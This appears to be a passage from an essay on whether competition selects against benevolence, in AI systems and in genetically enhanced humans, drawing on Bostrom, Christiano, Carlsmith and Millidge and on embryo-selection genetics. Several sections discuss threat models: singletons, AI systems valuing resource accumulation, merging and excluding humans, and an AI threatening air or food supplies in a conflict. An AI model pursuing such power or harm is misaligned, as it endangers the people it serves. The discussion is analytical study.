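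An authority with no neighbours would escape this. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control taxation and territory. A world government wouldn't count if independent space colonies were within reach. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton, and so could a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured each other and enforced it. Bostrom writes that a singleton could avoid bad evolutionary pathways by deliberately reshaping the population's fitness function. The tax in the example does this by changing which habits lead to growth.

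One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed avoiding a singleton by treating each family of copies as a single citizen with a fixed number of votes and a basic income, so that a family that multiplied would only divide its own share. The reply was that families who spent more on competing could attack the others by military, political or other means. An authority strong enough to prevent that would itself be a singleton.

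The remedy is dangerous because, as Bostrom warns, if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state today may lose people to its neighbours, learn from them or be overtaken by them, but a singleton has no neighbours. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might last forever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

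A singleton would stop selection between top-level powers, but it wouldn't necessarily stop value drift. A ruling group of enhanced people would have to hand power over to successors, who might have other values. An AI system could in principle rule from the same weights for centuries, which would preserve its values, good or bad, better than any human succession would.

### Copying the rival's strategy

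The spenders in the example lose because they spend early. They could instead save as much as their rivals and spend on what they value once growth slows. If this always works, good values don't put those who hold them at a lasting disadvantage.

The general claim is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses has no sure way to win. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow the same method as if playing second, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

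Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applied the idea to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence (power that is useful for many different goals). If people with good values controlled 99% of all resources, they could split into 99 groups, each as large as the bad AI's share, and copy what the AI did. They could then expect to keep about 99%.

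The proof about games doesn't show which moves the first player should make. In the comments on Christiano's post, the AI researcher Wei Dai raised a similar difficulty, that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. They could ask an AI system to do it for them, but if the system respects their mistaken wishes, it will do worse than an AI that pursues its own ends. Christiano answered that people could ask for money and continued control over it, and leave the method to the system. But he accepted that people might hand resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and he counted this as another way the assumption could fail.

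Wei Dai also pointed out that most people care less about the distant future than an AI might. Christiano thought this would give such an AI a one-time advantage but that the rest of the argument still held. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of what the universe might offer.

Christiano made a more hopeful argument in 2013. *Should we expect the future to be good* breaks it into three premises: people who care about the long term will have outsized influence on the future, they share Christiano's values, and if both hold, the future will be good by those values. The paper disputes all three and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. The first premise has some support, because patient people save more and their wealth grows faster. But ruthless people can also be patient, so selection for patience favours kindness only if kind people are more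 patient than ruthless ones.

Benevolence in particular faces a deeper problem, because strategy-stealing can preserve good aims for the far future while requiring people to give up good conduct in the meantime. Someone who wants to fill a distant galaxy with happy people can save now and spend later, but that will be too late for a child who is hungry today. A person who saved every penny and let the child starve would keep up with ruthless competitors by behaving as they do.

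Such a plan would also put good aims at risk. An enhanced person who has spent forty years acting ruthlessly for a good cause may no longer care about the cause, and AI models trained on records of successful ruthless behavior may learn the ruthlessness without the aims behind it.

### Races that coordination can end, and one that it can't

In a July 2025 talk on these questions, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects that AI will eventually outdo unaided human labour almost everywhere, but he notes that human values could still compete if they directed machine labour.

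An enhanced person supplies both labour and the values that direct it, so when a kind surgeon loses out to a ruthless one, kindness loses influence too. With AI, the labour and the values directing it can come from different sources. A benevolent owner could direct extremely competitive systems, and gentle, helpful systems could work for a ruthless owner. Enhanced people could also employ AI systems, and then their influence might depend more on what they told the machines to do than on their own talents.

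Carlsmith also distinguished two disadvantages of having good values. One is the technical difficulty of making an AI pursue them at all, for example because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. The other comes from the values themselves and would remain after engineers had solved the technical problem. Enhanced people don't need engineers to give them goals, but raising a child to be kind also takes effort, and nobody knows how to guarantee the result.

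Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two kinds of harmful competition. The first is a race that leaves all the competitors worse off, such as an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals. Hanson's model of space colonisation describes another such race, in which rival colonists burn most of the resources they find so that they can travel faster. Coordination can end these races because nobody wants the waste for its own sake and every participant would prefer a binding agreement to stop, though reaching one may be very hard.

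The other kind of competition puts good values at a disadvantage even when there is no such waste to eliminate. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent that wants paperclips would agree to stop burning galaxies for speed because it needs the material, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn them. Its rivals can't bargain with it, and they may be unable to copy its behavior without destroying what they hoped to keep.

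The size of the locusts' advantage would depend on physics. A spacecraft could carry instructions to build happy communities once there was nowhere left to expand, which would add almost nothing to its weight. Locusts would gain much more if burning whole star systems makes travel faster, or if attacking a settled system is easier than defending it.

Carlsmith conceded that the example is somewhat artificial, because it lets him choose the rival. Nothing guarantees that a pure locust will ever appear. He also said that competition might push ordinary agents some way in that direction, as they come to value the means of success for their own sake. Some people already do this when they go on accumulating money long after they have any use for it. Enhancement could give such people longer careers and greater abilities. An AI system could acquire a similar attachment if training rewarded it for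 gathering resources in many tasks.

The direct way to deal with a locust is to prevent anyone from creating it or to stop it from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of this, and that frightens him. Anyone with the power to suppress dangerous values when they first appear could also suppress harmless ones, and might end all growth and discovery.

### Which costs fall on whom

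Carlsmith listed several other costs that good agents might bear and ruthless ones avoid. They fall differently on enhanced people and AI systems.

A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or exploit people even when it would win by doing so. This puts an enhanced person with a conscience at a disadvantage, though people who can recognise that conscience may prefer to deal with them. An AI system that refuses to deceive has the same disadvantage and perhaps the same appeal, since customers don't want to be deceived. But customers may want the system to deceive others, and an owner who is tired of refusals can switch to another model in an afternoon, whereas a family can't replace a child's conscience so easily. Moral constraints also apply to political arrangements. Free societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too little evidence to rule out a crueller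 arrangement that would beat them.

Agents who protect the weak must spend resources on them, and their enemies can use the weak as hostages. Enhanced people with good values would look after children, the old and people without enhancements. Ruthless enhanced people could neglect these groups, but they would still need clean air, food and safety from plagues, so they would have some reason to spare the shared environment in a conflict. An AI system might not need these things. If it fought another AI that was protecting humans, it could threaten the air or the food supply at little risk to itself. Protecting the weak is therefore a much greater disadvantage for benevolent AI than for benevolent enhanced people whose rivals are also human.

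Keeping values from drifting takes effort that an indifferent rival saves. Someone who wants their successors to share their values has to teach, test and correct them. Exact copying would make this easy for AI systems, but developers also retrain their models. Suppose a child of benevolent parents has a 90% chance of being benevolent, and an AI lineage has a 99% chance of keeping its good values through each retraining. With four retrainings a year, the AI lineage has only about a 37% chance of keeping them through the 25 years of one human generation. So the AI lineage is more likely to lose its good values, even though each step is much safer, unless its developer keeps an old copy and is willing to go back to it.

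Cautious agents, who stop to consider whether a plan is right, may lose to those who don't. Parents who wait five years for evidence that a genetic intervention is safe delay it by a fifth of a 25-year generation. If AI developers release a new model every three months, a developer that tests for three months longer than its rivals falls a full generation behind. Caution is an advantage when the risk is real and the reckless agent bears the harm, but the harm often falls on other people. An AI developer may already have gained the market by the time its model causes damage.

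All enhanced people need sleep and a long childhood, whether they are kind or ruthless, so these needs give the ruthless no advantage over the kind. The needs become a disadvantage only when enhanced people compete with machines, and then what happens to all human values depends on the machines' goals.

### Competition as a source of kindness

Millidge argued the opposite case most fully in a keynote in San Diego in December 2025. He considered a world of perhaps trillions of competing AI systems, in which many writers expect every value except growth to disappear. His first objection was that plankton compete extremely harshly in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest.

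Millidge gave several reasons. Extra investment in any one ability eventually brings smaller returns. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it can't be the best at everything, and species that specialise leave room for others. Other species also evolve to counter a very successful one, which Millidge compared to people banding together against a would-be dictator. This kind of diversity answers the fear that the world will become uniform, but the world could still be ruthless, since a rich ecosystem can consist entirely of predators, parasites and prey.

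His second argument against that fear is that humans are products of harsh competition, yet they have affection, friendship and love. These feelings evolved, he argued, because groups that cooperate are stronger than individuals who fight each other. Anger and envy help maintain cooperation because they lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then built more abstract ideals, such as justice and charity, on these drives. Liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together.

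Millidge also rejected the common view that values flourish when competition relaxes, arguing that creatures under little pressure mostly drift at random and that most random changes are bad. If competition produced human kindness, a competitive society of AI systems might develop something similar. Language models have a head start because they have already learned human moral ideas from text.

He expected this only under the conditions for cooperation that theorists had already identified, and he added limited computing power as a less familiar condition. A rule such as "do not steal" saves people from calculating each time whether theft would benefit them. An agent that could always do the calculation would not need the rule. It might almost always cooperate without having anything that a moral philosopher would call a value.

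*Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* presents the argument that benevolence outcompetes aggressive and selfish values because people with cooperative values coordinate better, can trust one another and avoid infighting. It adds that AI could upset this by concentrating power. When many people steer a society, it is more moderate and more reliably benevolent than a random individual, but it might lose this quality if AI let one person or a few steer it.

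### Cooperation without kindness

Several commenters on Millidge's keynote accepted much of the biology but denied that it supports the hopeful conclusion. One drew on the distinction behind the definition of benevolence, between caring about a friend for the friend's sake and acting friendly because it is useful. People who act friendly because it is useful may do so out of habit for years, but they drop the habit when it stops being useful, just as teenagers stop asking for lifts once they learn to drive. The commenter thought such cooperation had no value in itself, however long it lasted.

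This reply is strong, but its strength differs between the two populations. People evolved to feel affection whether or not it benefits them in a given case, and enhanced people would inherit this tendency unless genetic choices or upbringing weakened it. An AI system's friendliness comes from human text and later training. It is unclear whether that friendliness resembles affection or a convenient habit, and the answer may vary between models. If it is a habit, a more capable model could abandon it more easily, because it would be better at detecting cases where friendliness isn't useful.

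Copying and merging raise another objection. A person who wants help has to win over other people, who have interests of their own. An AI system that gains more chips can run more copies of itself, which one commenter compared to zombies making more zombies. If copies do all the work, the system doesn't need to be trustworthy to anyone else. Millidge himself said that AI systems might merge with each other instead of trading. He compared this to the step from single cells to animals, and the cells of a liver cooperate very closely without being kind to each other.

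Merging wouldn't remove all conflict. Millidge expected some parts of a merged mind to begin reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do, so the mind would need defences. He also thought that minds would join only if the merged mind respected some of what they cared about. A commenter suggested that a newcomer with 1% of the bargaining power could get 1% of the weight in the merged mind's goals, but this protects only those who have something to bargain with. One commenter noted that families, friends and firms already combine their members' interests to some degree, but enhanced people can't merge their minds as AI systems could, and they will need each other's trust as long as they stay separate.

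The objection that matters most to ordinary people is that a coalition of machines might exclude them. A commenter observed that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would still be dead. Another pointed to what humans have done to other animals despite cooperating well with each other. In reply, Millidge conceded that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so systematically, and that the cooperation it produces need not involve humans or match what people think of as good.

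Enhanced people could also exclude the unenhanced, but in the first generations most of them would have unenhanced parents, cousins and friends. Those ties give them reasons to care that don't depend on what the unenhanced can offer in trade. AI systems have no human relatives. They currently need people to build chips, supply electricity and pay for their services, but they would need them less as machines took over the work. Millidge suggested bringing people into the machine society by connecting their brains directly to it. He also wanted as many AI systems as possible to start with decent values, so that together they could contain the few that didn't.

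## What selecting for intelligence does to human character

Family ties between enhanced and unenhanced people offer protection only if enhanced people can still feel affection. Most proposals for genetic enhancement aim at intelligence, but some of the DNA variants that raise intelligence may also affect character. Parents who only want a clever child could therefore unintentionally make the child more or less kind.

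### Choosing among embryos

Thousands of DNA variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers estimate their effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then add up the estimates for the variants an embryo carries. The sum, called a polygenic score, indicates a genetic tendency, but intelligence also depends a lot on upbringing and chance.

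In embryo selection, an IVF clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads the DNA and calculates the scores. The parents then decide which embryo to transfer. If they choose the highest score for intelligence, their expected gain over a random choice is

gain = m × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the predicted IQs within the batch, and m is how many standard deviations above the average the best embryo is expected to be. The value of m is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

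In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assume a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, which gives an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten and 18.8 from the best of a hundred. If additive genetic differences account for half the variation in intelligence, 7.5 points is the entire genetic spread among siblings, so these figures require an almost perfect genetic score. The independent writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculated a maximum of about 9 points for the best of ten when the score uses only common genetic variants. *How to Make Superbabies*, a post by a founder of a gene-editing company, estimates about 6 points for ten embryos and 12 for five hundred. Extra embryos soon add little, because each new one is less likely to beat the best so far. Some embryos also fail to implant, so parents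 may have to use their second or third choice.

A score can seem more accurate than it is. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early studies picked up genes that were common in well-off ethnic groups or families, whose children did well for social reasons. Such genes would not help a couple choose between their embryos. Researchers therefore check whether the sibling with the higher score also does better. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* reports that scores can predict up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people, and that family-level effects are especially strong for cognitive and educational traits. One newer commercial score correlates at about 0.45 with general ability among siblings, after a correction for unreliable tests. By the formula above, it would yield about seven points from ten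 embryos. Its makers keep the algorithm secret, so outsiders can't confirm its accuracy.

Parents can already buy such predictions. According to Michigan Public (2026), the American company Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus adds traits such as eye colour and left-handedness. Martschenko and Trejo (2026) list Genomic Prediction as a fourth provider of polygenic embryo selection. Prices reach $50,000 (Small, 2026). Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* compares the trade to Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, because no definitive set of genetic markers for intelligence exists. That criticism fits the more extravagant advertising, but a score that combines many weak genetic associations can still rank siblings somewhat better than chance. The start-up Heliospect, which offered parents an expected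 gain of 3 to 7 IQ points, began only around 2023. The children are still too young for a reliable test of adult ability, so any gain will take years to confirm.

### Several generations in a dish

Iterated embryo selection would repeat the process without waiting for anyone to grow up. A laboratory would select the embryos with the highest scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Each round reshuffles the DNA, so the best embryo in a new batch can carry more favourable variants than either of its parents. Shulman and Bostrom estimated gains of up to 65 IQ points from five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, and up to 130 from ten rounds, with diminishing returns.

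The main obstacle is turning human stem cells into working eggs and sperm. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on an effective altruism forum, cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first live birth from such cells. Researchers have already bred mice this way.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children in 2018, after injecting an editing tool into newly fertilised eggs. *How to Make Superbabies* puts the limit of this method at about five edits, because the editing tools must work within roughly a day and too many of them kill the cell. Gwern's *Embryo editing* puts the effect of one of the strongest known variants at about half an IQ point, so five edits would raise intelligence only slightly.

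The post's more ambitious plan is to edit stem cells in a loop. Technicians would repeatedly edit the cells, grow copies, and check them for errors, then turn one into an embryo. Stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole organism when grown in a laboratory, but a method published in December 2023 may preserve it. The post estimates that 500 edits would add about 50 IQ points. Achieving that gain requires knowing which variants cause higher intelligence, because many that are associated with it merely sit near the causal variant on the chromosome. The estimate also assumes that hundreds of small effects add up.

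### A score instead of a life

Embryos in a dish can't deceive or exploit one another, so ruthless behaviour gives them no advantage during the ten laboratory generations. In the donation game, helpers declined because helping lowered their fitness. But embryos are selected on their scores alone, so selection changes kindness only to the extent that kindness is correlated with the score.

Competition can still affect selection through the data behind the score. A score built from intelligence tests favours people who do well on them, whereas one built from income would favour whatever helped people get rich. If ruthless people earn more than others, laboratories using the income score would select for some of their ruthlessness along with their talent.

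Iterated selection in a dish also removes the safeguard of seeing how each generation turns out before breeding the next, as a cattle breeder does. No child is born until the last round is over, so if each round lowered kindness a little, parents would discover the combined effect of ten rounds only when their children grew up. Lo and Zhao's model of agents with a faulty test describes the same danger.

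### How kindness could change by accident

Geneticists use the term correlated response for a change in one trait that comes from selecting on another. For kindness, in ordinary standard deviations, it is

change in kindness = k × r × √h²

If selection raises the genetic tendency toward intelligence by k genetic standard deviations, the genetic tendency toward kindness shifts by k × r of its own genetic standard deviations. Here r is the genetic correlation, between −1 and 1, which measures how closely the two tendencies go together. (It is not the r used earlier for assortment.) The heritability h² is the share of the differences in kindness between people that genetic differences account for. One genetic standard deviation of kindness is √h² times the ordinary standard deviation of kindness, so the shift is k × r × √h² ordinary standard deviations.

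Suppose that iterated selection raises intelligence by 4 genetic standard deviations, which is about 42 IQ points if intelligence has a heritability of one half. Suppose also that kindness has a heritability of 0.4 and a genetic correlation of −0.1 with intelligence. Kindness then falls by about 0.25 standard deviations (4 × (−0.1) × 0.63 ≈ −0.25, where 0.63 is the square root of the heritability of kindness).

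A teacher might not notice such a difference in a class of enhanced children, but it matters more at the extremes. Suppose we call people ruthless if they are at least 3 standard deviations below the present average for kindness, and assume that kindness follows a bell curve whose spread stays the same. About 1,350 people in a million are ruthless now. After the fall in average kindness, about 3,000 would be. If the genetic correlation were +0.1 instead, average kindness would rise by the same amount and the number would drop to about 570.

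| Genetic correlation with kindness | Change in average kindness | Ruthless people per million |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.51 | 6,300 |
| −0.1 | −0.25 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,350 |
| +0.1 | +0.25 | 570 |
| +0.2 | +0.51 | 230 |
| +0.4 | +1.01 | 30 |

The heritability of 0.4 is typical of twin studies of personality. Current genetic scores rely on common genetic variants, which account for only about a tenth of the variation in personality. If selection acts only through them, the fall in the second row shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.13 standard deviations, and the number of ruthless people rises to about 2,000 per million.

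### Which sign is right

The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare genetic influences on intelligence and character. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior through a genome-wide association study meta-analysis* (Tielbeek et al., 2022) combined 28 samples totalling about 85,000 people and estimated a genetic correlation of −0.40 between antisocial behaviour and intelligence. If antisocial behaviour were simply the opposite of kindness, this would put enhanced people in the bottom row of the table, with far fewer ruthless people than today.

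That reading is too optimistic. Studies of antisocial behaviour count things like fights, arrests and broken rules, which often involve impulsive people, so they may miss a swindler who is never caught. Family-level influences also distort the genetic results. *Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports more of this confounding for externalising behaviour (acting out against rules and other people) than for ordinary personality traits. The association is also much weaker for the commercial intelligence score mentioned earlier. Among several thousand American children of European ancestry, those who scored one standard deviation higher showed only about 0.1 standard deviations less externalising behaviour.

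Genetic correlations between intelligence and emotional traits are also modest. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* found a genetic correlation of −0.19 between general cognitive ability and negative affect, the tendency to feel bad, and −0.06 for positive affect. Being in a good mood is not the same as being kind, but these results suggest that the example's correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 are realistic.

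Agreeableness, one of the five broad personality traits, is closer to kindness and covers compassion, respectfulness and trust. Anglim and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined data from more than 160,000 people. The strongest correlations between intelligence and the five traits were 0.20 for openness to experience and −0.09 for neuroticism, so the link with agreeableness was weaker still. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* found that more able people were less agreeable, with a correlation of −0.24. However, its agreeableness factor, drawn from 23 psychological variables, also reflected low hostility and low paranoia, so it isn't quite the usual trait. The larger body of data deserves more weight, but both studies measured people's traits, and correlations between traits can differ from correlations between the genetic tendencies behind them.

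Psychologists have also studied whether intelligence is linked to malevolent traits. *A meta-analytic review of the Dark Triad–intelligence connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found correlations near zero between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) found that intelligence had a correlation of −0.07 with psychopathy overall and −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder. Within psychopathy, more intelligent people scored lower on the emotional side, which includes callousness, but higher on the interpersonal side, which includes charm and manipulation. Selection for intelligence might therefore produce slightly fewer callous people but make those who remain more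 charming and manipulative.

### Clever groups and repeated games

Experiments with money at stake avoid some problems of questionnaires. *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (Garett Jones, 2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point rise in their university's average score on the SAT, the American admissions test. Wealthier students or a stronger campus culture might explain part of the difference between universities.

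Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos removed much of this doubt in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave participants a reasoning test, divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups that were otherwise similar, and had members of each group play repeated games with one another. Cooperation started at similar rates in both kinds of group, then rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The gap grew as small differences in how people responded to a partner's last move accumulated over many rounds. When the researchers grouped people by agreeableness or conscientiousness instead, these traits affected cooperation only temporarily.

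The higher-scoring players were not more generous, however. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared. Intelligent players had cooperated because it earned them more, and they noticed when it earned them less, as a calculating agent would under Nowak's rule for repeated dealings. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos's experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how enhanced people would treat outsiders who couldn't reciprocate.

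Selecting for intelligence more likely than not reduces impulsive harm such as violence and theft. Its effect on strategic ruthlessness, the kind of harm that would matter most in a very capable person, remains unclear.

### Outside the human range

A gain of 4 genetic standard deviations would take an average child to an IQ of about 142. The same gain could give the child of two unusually able parents abilities beyond those of anyone in the data. The correlations above come from ordinary people, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would hold at such high levels of ability.

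A genetic correlation between intelligence and kindness averages over thousands of variants, some that raise both traits and some that raise one while lowering the other. Selection for intelligence favors the variants with the strongest effects on it first. Once every embryo carries those, further gains must come from the remaining variants, whose average effect on kindness may be different.

Variants may also interact. Schwaba and colleagues note that identical twins tend to be more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins, who share half as much of the DNA that varies between people. Genetic effects that simply add up can't produce that pattern, though it may partly come from how twins answer personality questionnaires. If personality depends on combinations of variants, a genome with hundreds of deliberate changes could contain combinations that no human has ever had.

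Some of the link between intelligence and good conduct may come from social incentives. Clever children tend to do well at school and get good jobs, so they have more to lose from a conviction. An extra 40 IQ points wouldn't necessarily strengthen this motive, and might weaken it if they made people harder to catch.

According to *How to Make Superbabies*, breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing genetic variants. The post concedes that these chickens are unhealthy, because breeders cared about health only as far as it affected productivity. It recommends keeping the first enhanced generation mostly within the natural human range, since there is so little data on side effects beyond it. That advice applies at least as much to character as to health, because character flaws take far longer to detect than physical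 problems such as a weak heart.

### The case for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) that making people cleverer is dangerous unless they also become better. Their argument doesn't depend on a negative genetic correlation between intelligence and moral character. They observed that harming is easier than helping. A driver can kill several people by steering into a crowd, but can rarely save as many. As knowledge grows, more people gain the means to cause harm on a huge scale, and only one of them has to use it. Persson and Savulescu thought that human moral feelings, which evolved in small groups, improve much too slowly to keep up. They proposed looking for biological ways, in addition to education, to strengthen altruism and the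 sense of fairness.

The table supports part of this. Even with a favourable correlation of +0.1, a million enhanced people would include about 570 ruthless ones, each far more capable than a ruthless person today. If they could do, on average, three times as much damage as before, the total danger would rise even though their number had fallen by more than half.

John Harris, a philosopher who favours cognitive enhancement, argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that morality depends largely on reasoning, so making people cleverer is already a way of making them better. Many prejudices rest on false beliefs that a better thinker could correct. Harris also feared that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would remove the freedom that gives good conduct its worth. Persson and Savulescu replied that people who are already kind and fair are no less free than others, and that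 moral enhancement would only make more people like them. Their reply works for moderate enhancement, because a person with strong sympathy still has to decide what to do.

Harris's claim about reasoning is weaker for people who enjoy harming others or feel nothing about it. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that some people with malevolent traits would change them if they could, while others endorse their traits and see empathy as weakness. More intelligence would help those who endorse their traits pursue what they already want.

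Elizabeth Fenton argued in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010) that delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is available might prevent moral enhancement from ever being developed, because developing it would require great scientific progress. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect method, but it doesn't show that a laboratory able to select for moral traits as well as intelligence should select only for intelligence.

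### Screening against malevolence

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose reducing the number of people with extreme levels of four "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism), a narrower aim than making everyone better. They don't advocate genetic enhancement, but argue that if it happens, selecting against these traits would be especially important among highly intelligent people, who would probably hold a large share of influential positions.

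One suggestion is to reject embryos whose polygenic scores for dark traits are above roughly the 99th percentile. This would barely change the average, so it would leave most human variety intact. The dark traits also seem to share genetic influences, so selecting against one should reduce the others and increase benevolent traits.

The benefit depends heavily on how much of the variation in ruthlessness the score explains. Rejecting the 1% of embryos with the highest scores would prevent about half of the ruthless people in the earlier example if the score explained half the variation, but only about one in twenty if it explained 5%.

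Current scores for personality are much closer to the weak case. Twin studies attribute 30% to 60% of personality differences to genes, but Schwaba and colleagues attribute about 10% to common variants, which limits any score built from those variants. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* found 208 places in the genome linked to neuroticism and only three linked to agreeableness. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) has since combined 46 groups of participants, with 611,037 to 1.14 million people for each trait. Even so, Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*) that some genetic influence will remain unexplained after geneticists map the rare variants.

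Agreeableness also has the least consistent genetic associations of the five traits. Schwaba and colleagues report that these associations correlate at 0.72 on average between different groups of people, compared with 0.90 for the other four traits. They suggest that cultures may judge the same behaviour differently, so a sarcastic person might seem disagreeable in one country and funny in another. If so, a clinic that selected for agreeableness could be selecting for behaviour that only some cultures consider agreeable.

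Dark traits are harder still to measure. Most tests use interviews or questionnaires, and Althaus and Baumann warn that clever malevolent people can lie in their answers. Malevolent people with good self-control are also rarely diagnosed or convicted. A genetic study of prisoners would therefore find variants for impulsive violence and might miss those for patient manipulation. Selecting against only the variants for impulsive violence could leave a population whose remaining ruthless members were unusually disciplined.

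Althaus and Baumann also consider screening adults before they take powerful posts, using reports from former colleagues or, eventually, brain scans. This is difficult because ruthless people are rare. Suppose a test detects 90% of ruthless people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 1,350 people in a population of a million were ruthless, the test would flag about 51,000 people, of whom only 2.4% would be ruthless. That share would be higher among candidates for high office if ruthless people are more common there, but the test would still need a second check.

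The power to select character invites abuse. A government could label independence an antisocial tendency and breed for obedience. Well-meaning parents could also go too far, since a very trusting child is easy to exploit. Althaus and Baumann think shifting personality by more than one or two standard deviations could do more harm than good.

Selecting for two traits also reduces the gain in each. Suppose a couple with ten embryos has an intelligence score and an unrelated score that explains 4% of the variation in psychopathy. Choosing on the intelligence score alone would raise the child's expected IQ by seven points, and choosing on the psychopathy score alone would lower expected psychopathy by about 0.22 standard deviations. If the parents weigh both scores equally, they can expect a gain of about five IQ points and a reduction in psychopathy of 0.15 standard deviations.

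## Parents, states and enhanced adults competing for advantage

Parents who give a psychopathy score the same weight as an intelligence score when choosing an embryo give up about two IQ points. That may seem a bad trade-off to parents competing with neighbours who choose on intelligence alone, if both children will later apply for the same university place.

### Taller sons

The economist Fred Hirsch described the general problem in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more of it than others. Someone who stands on tiptoe in a crowd sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Hirsch argued that economic growth can't satisfy the demand for such goods because it can't put everyone ahead of everyone else.

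Height is the usual genetic example. Tall men earn more on average and find partners more easily, but the advantage comes from being taller than other men. Suppose two families are each planning a son. If one son ends up taller, he gains 3 units of wellbeing and the shorter one loses 3. Making a son taller costs 1 unit in fees, food and health. The first family's result is then:

| | Second family does nothing | Second family chooses a taller son |
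|---|---|---|
| First family does nothing | 0 | −3 |
| First family chooses a taller son | 2 | −1 |

Each family does better by choosing a taller son, whatever the other family does, so both do. Neither son gains an advantage, and each family ends up at −1 instead of 0. The next generation starts out equal again, so the families have the same reason to pay for more height.

*Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* (Gyngell and Douglas, 2014) discusses the race to have taller sons as one of several that could start if states let parents choose their children's traits freely, an arrangement the philosopher Robert Nozick called a genetic supermarket. Some costs of this race would fall on everyone. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and his co-authors mention the expense of redesigning buildings and vehicles, and taller people also need more food and fuel. Parents who think only of their own son will ignore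 most of these costs.

Gyngell and Douglas expect the race for height to have limits. Taller women are no happier than shorter ones once researchers control for health and earnings, so parents of daughters have less reason to join. Extreme height also strains the heart and makes it harder to find a partner. But these limits might take effect late. Families will keep adding height as long as the next increase harms their sons less than falling behind would, and by the time they stop, their sons will already bear the harm from all the earlier increases.

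### How far intelligence is positional

Intelligence is only partly positional. A high IQ helps someone get into medical school only if other applicants score lower, but the same intelligence may later help them notice a bleeding artery during surgery, which benefits the patient however clever other surgeons are.

The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly and the economist Garett Jones argued in 2020 that cognitive enhancement has large benefits for others. In their view, a person's prosperity depends heavily on the traits of the people around them, and intelligent populations cooperate better and trust each other more. Experiments with groups that scored higher on intelligence tests fit this claim, although those players cooperated only while it benefited them.

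We can add such a benefit to the two-family game. Suppose the families now choose whether to enhance their children's intelligence. The cost and the gain from being ahead stay the same, but each enhanced child also brings each family 2 units. If both families enhance, each gets 3 instead of −1. They still compete for rank, but both are better off than if neither had enhanced. This is true whenever each enhanced child brings each family more than half a unit.

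Nobody has measured the real figure for genetic enhancement. The National Academies' *Enhancement*, a chapter of a 2017 American report on genome editing, describes the worry that enhancement would mainly benefit the enhanced person. Following the philosopher John Rawls, it suggests that people might tolerate the resulting inequality if enhancement also helped those who are worst off. Whether it would help them depends on what enhanced people do with their abilities. A gifted person could become a surgeon who helps others or a swindler who harms them, so the case for a race in intelligence depends partly on the character of the children it produces.

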